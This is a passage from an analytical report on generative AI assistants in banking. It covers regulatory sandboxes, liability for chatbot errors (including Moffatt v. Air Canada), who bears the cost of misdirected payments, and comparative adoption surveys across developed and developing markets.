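One proposed remedy, a filter that rewrites questions before they reach the model, is less convincing. In the HKMA's example, "Is this product suitable for an elderly retiree?" might become a question about someone with "a low-risk tolerance and fixed income". The filter is meant to prevent assumptions based on age, but this rewrite assumes that elderly retirees avoid risk and live on a fixed income. A retired customer with a large portfolio and a high tolerance for risk would get an answer meant for someone in a different financial position.

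The published results give little evidence of how reliable the chatbot was. Users rated 86% of outputs favourably, but that figure covers other uses as well as the chatbot. The HKMA recommends measuring how often a chatbot hallucinates and how long it takes to reply, but the case study gives neither figure. The trial was mainly useful for uncovering mistakes before they could harm customers. HKMA (2025) encouraged all the city's banks to use the lessons but did not require them to.

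The next round has 30 institutions and 36 uses, according to Cheng (2026) in *Hong Kong selects pilots for agentic AI sandbox*. Hang Seng Bank is testing an "AI judge" that checks a chatbot's replies before the customer sees them, as the Hong Kong newspaper 信報 reports in *恒生兩個用例入選金管局GenA.I.沙盒++*. The idea is promising, but a judge based on a similar model may accept the same false statements the chatbot makes. The bank should publish both how many false replies the judge stops and how many it lets through.

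The HKMA has also moved on to rules for agents. It issued an AI supervisory framework for banks in October 2026 (卢, *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI*, 2026). In November it launched Project SAGE to study how agents might carry out financial tasks and how to establish an agent's identity and authority (EconoTimes, *Hong Kong Launches Project SAGE to Study AI Agents in Finance*, 2026).

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

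The best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong answer concerns an airline. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt looked for flights from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website. The chatbot said that a customer who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, and Air Canada refused.

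Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In February 2024 it found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. This required five things, and the tribunal found all of them:

- Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care.
- The chatbot's statement was misleading.
- The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
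- Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement.
- Moffatt had lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, representatives or a chatbot. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The link did not excuse the airline, because a customer had no reason to know that one page was more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

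A bank would find it at least as hard to deny responsibility for its assistant's answers, because the assistant is in the bank's own app, often under a brand name, and the customer has to log in to use it. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that repaying a loan early is free, and the bank then charges £300 when the customer repays. The loan agreement may well mention the charge, but the customer asked the assistant so as not to have to search the agreement.

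In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 could also help customers. What a company says about its service becomes a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding about that service. A bank that promised free repayment could then have to provide it, without the customer having to prove negligence. However, the company can qualify a statement on the same occasion. A clear warning beside the answer, such as "check the charge in your agreement before you repay", may therefore protect the bank far better than a sentence in terms the customer accepted two years earlier. Ryt Bank's terms, for example, leave customers to judge the assistant's accuracy, but a court might not let a bank rely on such a term for a question only the bank can answer.

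Moffatt has limited value as a precedent. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, even in Canada. The case was also decided on negligence, and Air Canada gave little evidence about how it kept the chatbot accurate. A bank that had tested its assistant thoroughly could argue that it was not careless, even if one answer in 10,000 was false. A customer without a record of the chat, such as the screenshot Moffatt had, might not even be able to prove what the chatbot said.

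The bank may also have to pay such claims itself. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, cites a study that found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025 and that standard insurance policies left significant gaps in coverage. The percentage makes the problem look larger than it is because the number of lawsuits started near zero.

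### A wrong payment that the customer approved

Liability is harder to assign for a wrong payment than for a wrong answer, because the customer has usually tapped a button to approve the payment. Suppose a customer of a British bank has two saved payees, a plumber called Mike Tan and a former flatmate called Mike Tanner. The customer types "send £200 to Mike Tan". The assistant picks the wrong payee, the screen shows "£200 to Mike Tanner", and the customer taps Approve.

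Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, the customer will probably bear the loss at first. The customer authorised the payment by tapping Approve, which counts as consent, and the bank sent the money to the account specified in the order. The bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the £200 and, if it fails, give the customer the information needed to make a legal claim against Tanner. The UK's reimbursement requirement for scams doesn't apply, because nobody deceived the customer. A check on the recipient's name wouldn't have helped, since the name and the account both belonged to Tanner.

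The regulations excuse a bank when the customer provides the wrong account details. The customer could argue that this doesn't apply here, because they gave the right name and the bank's software chose the account. The bank would reply that the customer adopted those details by approving them. The regulations don't resolve this, because they were written for people typing account numbers into a form. The customer could also claim that the bank failed to take reasonable care in providing its assistant, or go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides what is fair in the circumstances and might make the bank pay some or all of the £200.

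The Consumer Duty may help here too. It requires "appropriate friction", meaning enough of a pause for customers to understand what they are about to do. The ombudsman might reasonably ask why the bank didn't show both Mikes and ask which one the customer meant, since the customer would almost certainly have chosen correctly.

If the screen had shown "£200 to Mike Tan" but the money had still gone to Tanner, the customer would not have consented to that payment, so the bank would normally have to refund it by the end of the next business day. The bank would also have to prove that it had recorded the payment accurately and that no fault in its service had affected it. To do so, it needs an exact copy of what the customer saw. An assistant that discards conversations weakens both the bank's defence and the customer's evidence.

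The United States reaches similar results under different rules. Regulation E's protection against unauthorised transfers doesn't apply, because the customer started and approved the payment to Mike Tanner. But the regulation also lists an "incorrect" transfer as an error. If the screen showed Mike Tan, the customer has a strong claim that the transfer was incorrect, and the bank would have to correct it. If the screen showed Mike Tanner, the customer can argue that the bank's software didn't follow the typed instruction, while the bank can argue that the approved details were the instruction. The outcome is uncertain, and most people wouldn't hire a lawyer over such a small sum.

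| What the customer approved | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| "£200 to Mike Tanner" | Customer, unless the bank recovers the money or loses a complaint | Probably the customer, but unsettled |
| "£200 to Mike Tan", though the money went to Tanner | Bank | Bank |

The confirmation step therefore also moves much of the cost of a mistake to customers who don't notice the mistake. This gives a bank less reason to improve the screen than if it paid for every mistake.

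Brazil might treat the customer better. Pix has a return procedure for fraud and for operational failures by a bank, but not for payments that customers misdirect themselves. If an assistant picks the wrong payee, that looks more like a failure by the bank, although the bank could again argue that the customer approved the payment. Brazil's consumer code also makes companies liable for defective services even if they were not careless, unless the customer or a third party was solely to blame. A customer who overlooked a wrong name that the bank had filled in would have a good argument that the bank shared the blame.

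India's committee recommended that financial institutions remain liable to customers for any loss, but that supervisors go easier on an institution that followed proper safety procedures and had an isolated failure. An institution would lose this leniency if it repeated the breach, was grossly negligent or failed to fix a known problem. Separating the customer's compensation from the bank's punishment is sensible, because the customer needs the money back however careful the bank was.

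### Whether strict rules keep useful services from customers

Bankers object that every rule hurts people who would have benefited from the service. If a bank spends two years documenting an assistant that can freeze a stolen card in ten seconds, thieves will empty some accounts in the meantime. Customers who have trouble reading forms or live far from a branch may lose the most. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* credits the new US model-risk guidance with recognising the risk of not using models, whereas the 2011 guidance aimed to prevent the use of bad ones.

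Supervisors largely accept this. The OCC writes that AI with adequate controls can lower costs and expand access to financial services. Supervisors match the rules to the possible harm, so a bank can quickly launch an assistant that explains fees and take longer over one that sends money. They also let banks test assistants with them before a full launch, as in Hong Kong. The UK's FCA says relying on broad principles has been critical to keeping pace with the technology, and it also lets companies test AI with it. The Mills Review's recommendations, as listed by the law firm HSF Kramer, include a larger AI Lab for this testing and preparations for "agentic finance".

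Broad principles are harder for small banks to follow. *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* (Lai, 2026) reports that the industry has responded well to Hong Kong's approach to agents, but that smaller banks could struggle to govern their models. If testing and documentation cost $2 million a year, that is 10 cents per customer for a bank with 20 million customers and $20 per customer for a bank with 100,000. The small bank may sensibly buy a finished assistant or limit its own to general answers.

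The objection is weaker for compensation. The earlier estimate for Ryt Bank was that 80,000 payments a month would include 20 wrong ones that customers failed to notice. If each was for RM100 and the bank recovered nothing, refunding them all would cost RM2,000 a month, or 2.5 sen per payment. The real cost would be higher because some customers would make false claims, and the bank would need good records to reject those. But a bank can afford to refund its assistant's mistakes if the assistant is as accurate as the bank believes, and an assistant isn't ready to send money if those refunds would be ruinous.

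## How far banks have got in developed and developing markets

Financial companies in richer countries use more AI overall, but banks in Malaysia and Brazil already offer generative assistants that prepare payments. A bank's size and age seem to affect its progress at least as much as its country does.

### What the surveys count

The broadest evidence comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which surveyed 352 financial companies around the world between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 27% had fully deployed AI-powered customer support, and another 46% were still piloting or developing it. The category may also include tools for staff, such as Bank of America's EricaAssist. More than half of the companies were fintechs (newer financial companies built around technology), and companies keen on AI were probably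 more likely to respond.

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) surveyed 612 lenders and other institutions between February and May 2025. They held close to 90% of the sector's assets, but only 127 (20.8%) were using or developing AI. Those 127 had 583 AI applications live or in development, about 91 of which (15.6%) were for customer support. Even if each of these belonged to a different institution, no more than 15% of those surveyed would have had one.

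The UK figures are older. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024) reports a survey by the Bank and the FCA of 118 firms, 50 of them UK banks or building societies. Three quarters were using AI. Probably no more than 33% were using it for customer support, including chatbots, because 33% were using it for fraud detection, the third most common use. Another 36% expected to start using it for customer support within three years. The regulators asked firms to complete a new survey by 31 July 2026 (Berchem, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026).

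Two African surveys reported higher AI adoption among banks than India's survey did among lenders as a whole. In the Central Bank of Kenya's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence in the Banking Sector*, 66% of commercial banks said they had adopted AI. Moonstone's *FSCA and PA publish comprehensive study into AI use in financial sector* gives a figure of 52% for banks in South Africa.

| Market | Date | Respondents | Using AI at all | Using AI for customer support |
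|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2024 | 118 financial firms | 75% | Probably 33% or less |
| South Africa | October–December 2024 | About 2,100 financial firms | 10.6% (banks: 52%) | Generative chatbots mostly planned |
| Kenya | March 2025 | 125 lenders and credit bureaus | 50% (commercial banks: 66%) | About 22% |
| India | February–May 2025 | 612 lenders and other institutions | 20.8%, including AI in development | 15% at most, including AI in development |
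| Worldwide | October 2025–January 2026 | 352 financial companies | 81% at least piloting | 27%, plus 46% in pilot or development |

These figures are a poor basis for ranking the countries because they count every bank equally, whatever its size. India's survey included many small co-operative banks, and none of those in the smallest tier used AI. In a country where ten large banks had 80% of customers and 90 small banks had the rest, an assistant at every large bank and no small one would reach 80% of customers, but only 10% of banks would have one.

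A bank that says it uses AI may be doing very little with it. In Kenya, 66% of commercial banks said they had adopted AI, but 53% placed themselves at the lowest of five levels, which means an early interest in AI and a few experiments. Only 47% were above that level, so at least 19%, or about seven banks, must have counted this early stage as adoption.

Figures for generative AI have a similar problem because they can include banks that use it only internally. EMARKETER's *Banks’ genAI adoption accelerates as optimism abounds* reports that 47% of medium-sized and large banks in one survey had rolled it out "either internally or in a client-facing application". This would include a bank whose staff use an LLM to summarise documents. In a May 2025 survey for Temenos, which sells banking software, 11% of more than 400 banks worldwide had implemented generative AI and 43% were in the process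 of doing so (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

These figures don't measure whether customers got the right answer, and many institutions may not know. Of the 127 institutions that told the RBI they used or were developing AI, only 14% monitored its performance in real time and 18% kept audit logs.

### Richer and poorer countries compared

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked companies in both groups of countries the same survey questions, so the results can be compared directly. In richer countries, 51% were using AI at scale or had transformed their business with it, compared with 32% in poorer ones. The centre used the World Bank's income groups, which differ slightly from the IMF's list. For example, the World Bank classes Poland and Saudi Arabia as high-income countries, while the IMF lists them as emerging economies.

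A slightly higher share of companies had deployed agents in poorer countries (26%) than in richer ones (21%). With fewer than 200 companies in each group, this gap could easily be due to chance. The sample from poorer countries also had a higher proportion of fintechs, which tend to adopt new technology sooner.

Examples from individual banks show more clearly what customers can use. The table sorts some of the main ones by how far the banks had got by late 2026.

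| Stage | Developed markets | Developing markets |
|---|---|---|
| Generally available | Bank of America's Erica, which prepares payments without an LLM writing its replies; generative answers in NatWest's Cora | Ryt Bank's payments by chat; Bradesco's Pix payments by text or voice |
| Pilot or partial rollout | Commonwealth Bank's Companion; NatWest's Spending Chat | Itaú's ia.i; UPI payments inside ChatGPT |
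| Announced or in development | KB Kookmin's and Woori's new phone assistants in South Korea | NPCI's system for agents that pay without asking each time, now on hold |

Developed and developing markets both have entries at every stage. Developing markets are ahead in one respect, because Ryt Bank and Bradesco let customers in general use generative AI to prepare payments. But the entries cover a few well-documented banks rather than a representative sample, and payments by chat also exist in South Korea, a developed market.

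### South Korea: joining the call to the screen

*챗봇 저물고 'AI 에이전트' 개막···은행권 AX 현주소는* (김, 2026) gives an example of a typed payment in a South Korean banking app. When a customer types "send 1,000 won to a friend" (1,000 won is less than a dollar), the AI searches the customer's recent transfers and suggests the most likely recipient. The customer then checks the name and enters a PIN, so this is level 3 authority.

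The request is vaguer than Ryt Bank's "Transfer RM10 to Mike" because it doesn't name the recipient. The software has to guess which friend the customer means, and a frequent recipient may be the wrong one. For example, a customer who splits rent with one friend every month but owes another for lunch could easily see the wrong name.

Callers can't see how a voice assistant has transcribed their words, and South Korean banks are also trying to fix this. In September, 류 (2026) reported in *은행 AI 상담, 전화·화면으로…'멀티모달 금융창구' 경쟁* that KB Kookmin Bank was upgrading its phone bot with an LLM, retrieval and new speech technology. The new version would display the conversation as text on the caller's smartphone and open the relevant screen when needed.

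This could catch some of the mistakes that NatWest's researchers found in speech recognition. In Korean, 110,000 is *sibil-man* and 120,000 is *sibi-man*, which are easy to confuse on a bad line. A caller who said 110,000 but sees "120,000 won" on the screen can correct it before the bank acts on it. The screen is also better for details that are hard to take in by ear, such as an account number or a list of fees.

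The design helps less if the caller is driving, is using a landline or can't see the screen well. The voice and the screen could also give different amounts, so the bank would need to decide which one counts as the customer's instruction. The screen is the better choice because the customer can check it again.

Woori Bank was building a similar service with a narrower role for the LLM. Requests with a set procedure, such as looking up an account or issuing a document, would follow the existing steps, while generative AI would answer more complicated questions. Customers could listen to spoken guidance while they agreed to terms or checked documents on the screen. Woori's plans for December 2026 covered ten tasks.

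This division limits the damage an LLM can do, because a mistake in an answer does not change the customer's account. Like Commonwealth Bank's system, it still depends on routing each request correctly. A customer who asks "why can't I get my certificate?" might want an explanation or the certificate itself.

Neither bank's new phone service was live when 류 described it. In March, KB Kookmin had also begun upgrading its typed chatbot from keywords and prepared answers to generated replies. So even in a technologically advanced developed market, large banks were still replacing the older design in 2026.

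### A Dutch bank near the top of a weak field

In the euro area, the Dutch online bank bunq came second in a 2026 comparison of 20 banking chatbots. The research company BehindLogin observed verified customers using the chatbots in their own banking apps. Turner, in *New Benchmark Finds Banking Chatbots Falling Short*, reports that Revolut came first and that the field as a whole did poorly:

- Seven of the 20 could reliably understand requests in ordinary language.
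- Nine made meaningful use of the customer's own data.
- Six could complete a task involving the account without sending the customer elsewhere.

Observing real customers is a strength, because they don't phrase their requests to suit the software. But Turner does not give the number of customers or conversations, and a bank's place in the ranking does not show how often its chatbot is right. A bank could come second out of 20 and still have a high failure rate if most of the others were bad.

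BehindLogin also gave awards for particular strengths to Bank of America, Starling and Monzo. All five winners come from the United States, the United Kingdom or the Netherlands, so the awards do not show how banks in developing markets would have done. Within developed markets, they show that many banks' chatbots still have little more than level 1 authority. Sending a customer to another page can be sensible for a risky payment, but it is harder to defend when the customer only wants to find a transaction.

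### Kenya and South Africa

In Kenya, 43% of the institutions that had adopted AI used it for customer service, compared with 65% for credit risk and 54% for cybersecurity. Absa, for example, uses chatbots to handle customers' enquiries, according to *How AI is redefining Kenya's banking sector*, an opinion piece in The Standard. The proportion should grow, as 89% of commercial banks told the Central Bank of Kenya that they were likely to adopt AI for customer service. Banks often do less than they expect to, though, especially when their survey answers don't commit them to anything.

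In 2025, 44% of the institutions in a Central Bank of Kenya survey spent nothing on research and development, and another 33% spent less than 5 million shillings (about $39,000). TechTrendsKE's *CBK's Innovation Survey Paints a Thin Picture of Research Spending Inside Banks* (2026) adds that Kenya's banking sector relies heavily on digital systems from outside suppliers. A bank with no research budget can still buy a chatbot, but it may struggle to test it in its customers' languages or fix the mistakes it finds.

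South Africa's larger banks have more money. Among the banks there that used AI, 45% planned to invest more than 30 million rand (about $1.6 million) in it in 2024. They used generative AI mainly for internal work, such as drafting and summarising documents, and chatbots for customers were mostly still at the planning stage. Bank of America also introduced generative tools for staff first.

Kenyan customers seem fairly happy with their banks' AI. In the Kenya Bankers Association's 2025 survey, which drew 40,854 responses, 76.8% of customers said AI tools had improved their satisfaction at least moderately, according to the business site Khusoko. The share was 80.3% among customers aged 18 to 25 and 68.4% among those aged 65 and over.

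But the question covered chatbots, fraud alerts and personalised services together. In Consumer Reports' US survey, people were far more positive about AI in fraud alerts than about chatbots. If Kenyans feel the same way, the combined figure makes chatbots look much more popular than they are.

The share of customers who said their bank always dealt with complaints within two days also fell, from 75.4% in 2024 to 66.5% in 2025, although overall satisfaction with customers' main banks rose. The survey does not show that chatbots contributed to the fall. A bank could check by comparing resolution times for complaints that started with its chatbot and similar ones that started by phone.

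### Four explanations for the differences

Old core systems help explain why some banks have got further than others with assistants, but they explain less of the difference between countries. A core system is the software that keeps a bank's accounts and processes its transactions, and at an established bank it may be decades old. An assistant can't show a payment or freeze a card unless it can connect to that software.

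In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 82% of fintechs were at least piloting AI for customer support, compared with 67% of traditional institutions. This 15-point gap is probably wider than the gap between richer and poorer countries, because customer support was not among the five uses where those countries differed most, and the smallest of those five gaps was 12 points. But fintechs made up a larger share of the sample in poorer countries, which may hide part of the difference between the two groups of countries.

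Lenders told the RBI that they preferred simple models partly because these worked with their older systems. Ryt Bank opened in 2025 with no older systems to work around, which may help explain why it moved faster than Maybank. But Itaú and Bradesco are established banks too. An old core system slows a bank down but doesn't stop it, particularly if the bank can afford engineers to build around it.

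Higher staff costs should put developed markets ahead, because each conversation a bank automates there saves more money. Suppose a conversation takes an employee six minutes, and an assistant costs $2 million to build plus 10 cents per conversation. If staff cost $30 an hour, the bank saves $2.90 per conversation and recovers its investment after about 690,000 conversations. If staff cost $3 an hour, it saves only 20 cents per conversation and needs 10 million to recover its investment.

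This fits the greater overall use of AI in richer countries. Assistants may still be worthwhile in poorer ones, because a very large bank such as Bradesco can reach 10 million conversations quickly. A new bank may also want an assistant to attract customers, regardless of how much it saves on staff.

Mobile banking and other older technology probably explain much of the fall in clerical jobs at Kenyan banks, so the fall is weaker evidence of AI adoption than it looks. The banks cut clerical staff by 5.5% in 2024, and the central bank attributed this to automation, according to Radio Generation's *AI adoption drives 5.5pc drop in bank clerical jobs*. But total bank employment rose by 2.4%, clerical jobs had also fallen the year before, and most institutions in the central bank's AI survey had barely started using AI.

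**Limited access to phones and data** restricts who can use an assistant, but it doesn't seem to be holding back banks whose customers already use mobile banking. In the Kenyan customer survey, 60.1% ranked mobile banking as their first choice. India's UPI handles billions of payments a month. Figures like these leave out people without a bank account or a smartphone, whom an app-based assistant can't reach. The cost of mobile data can also limit use, since a voice message or a photograph of a bill uses far more data than a line of text.

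A good payment network may matter more than the phone. Brazil, India and Malaysia all have national systems that move money instantly, so an assistant has one standard way to pay people at other banks. Nouran Youssef and Karim Mouaffak of the Arab Monetary Fund write in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's report that some Arab countries have digital identity systems and instant payments that support more advanced AI, while others still have fragmented systems and incomplete data. But a payment network is not enough on its own, since India has one and spoken payments are still not very popular there.

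Language coverage has more effect on which customers get a good assistant than on which countries have one. A bank in a developed market can serve fewer languages than one in a developing market. Ryt Bank's assistant in Malaysia works in three languages, while NatWest's fraud agent in the UK accepts only English.

Training can narrow the gap between languages, as it did for Hindi in NPCI's model for payment problems. But Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, and banks may find far less training text in languages with fewer speakers. Institutions told the RBI that multilingual chatbots could help them reach people banks serve poorly, but also named sparse data, cost and gaps in financial literacy as obstacles.

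Whichever of the four explanations holds, a bank's size also matters. In the Temenos survey, 79% of banks with more than $250 billion in assets had generative AI or were introducing it, compared with about 40% of those with less than $10 billion. The Bank of England found that large UK banks had a median of 39 uses for AI, against nine for all firms. In India, too, AI was mostly confined to larger institutions. A large bank can spread the cost of building and testing an assistant over more customers, so a big Brazilian bank may well be ahead of a small American one.

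### Customers who ask an outside chatbot

Banks also face pressure from assistants they do not control. Forrester's *Beyond Chatbots* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 31% of consumers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom used conversational AI for at least some personal finance questions. It adds that "24% of them" used tools outside their bank, such as ChatGPT or Gemini.

How much outside AI tools threaten banks depends on whom Forrester meant by "them". If the 24% is a share of the people who use AI for money questions, which is the literal reading, only about 7% of all consumers use outside tools. If it is a share of all consumers, more than three quarters of the people who ask AI about money go outside their bank. The second reading fits better with Forrester's warning that outside assistants are rapidly becoming the first place people take financial questions. Forrester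 was also promoting a conference session on the subject.

A bank has an advantage over general tools such as ChatGPT when the answer depends on the customer's account. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether they can afford a £600 holiday may get sensible general advice, but unless they share their finances, it won't take into account the £900 in rent due on Friday. In a Deloitte survey, 72% of bank customers hesitated to tell generative AI tools about their financial situation, and 64% worried that the tools might favour certain banks' products (*Survey finds many bank customers use gen AI, but don’t trust it*, ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

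A bank's assistant benefits from this advantage only if it uses the account data, and fewer than half of the chatbots in BehindLogin's comparison did so meaningfully. A bank that limits its chatbot to general answers is competing with ChatGPT where ChatGPT is strongest. The bank could give its chatbot level 2 authority, which lets it explain the customer's own spending, without letting it move money.
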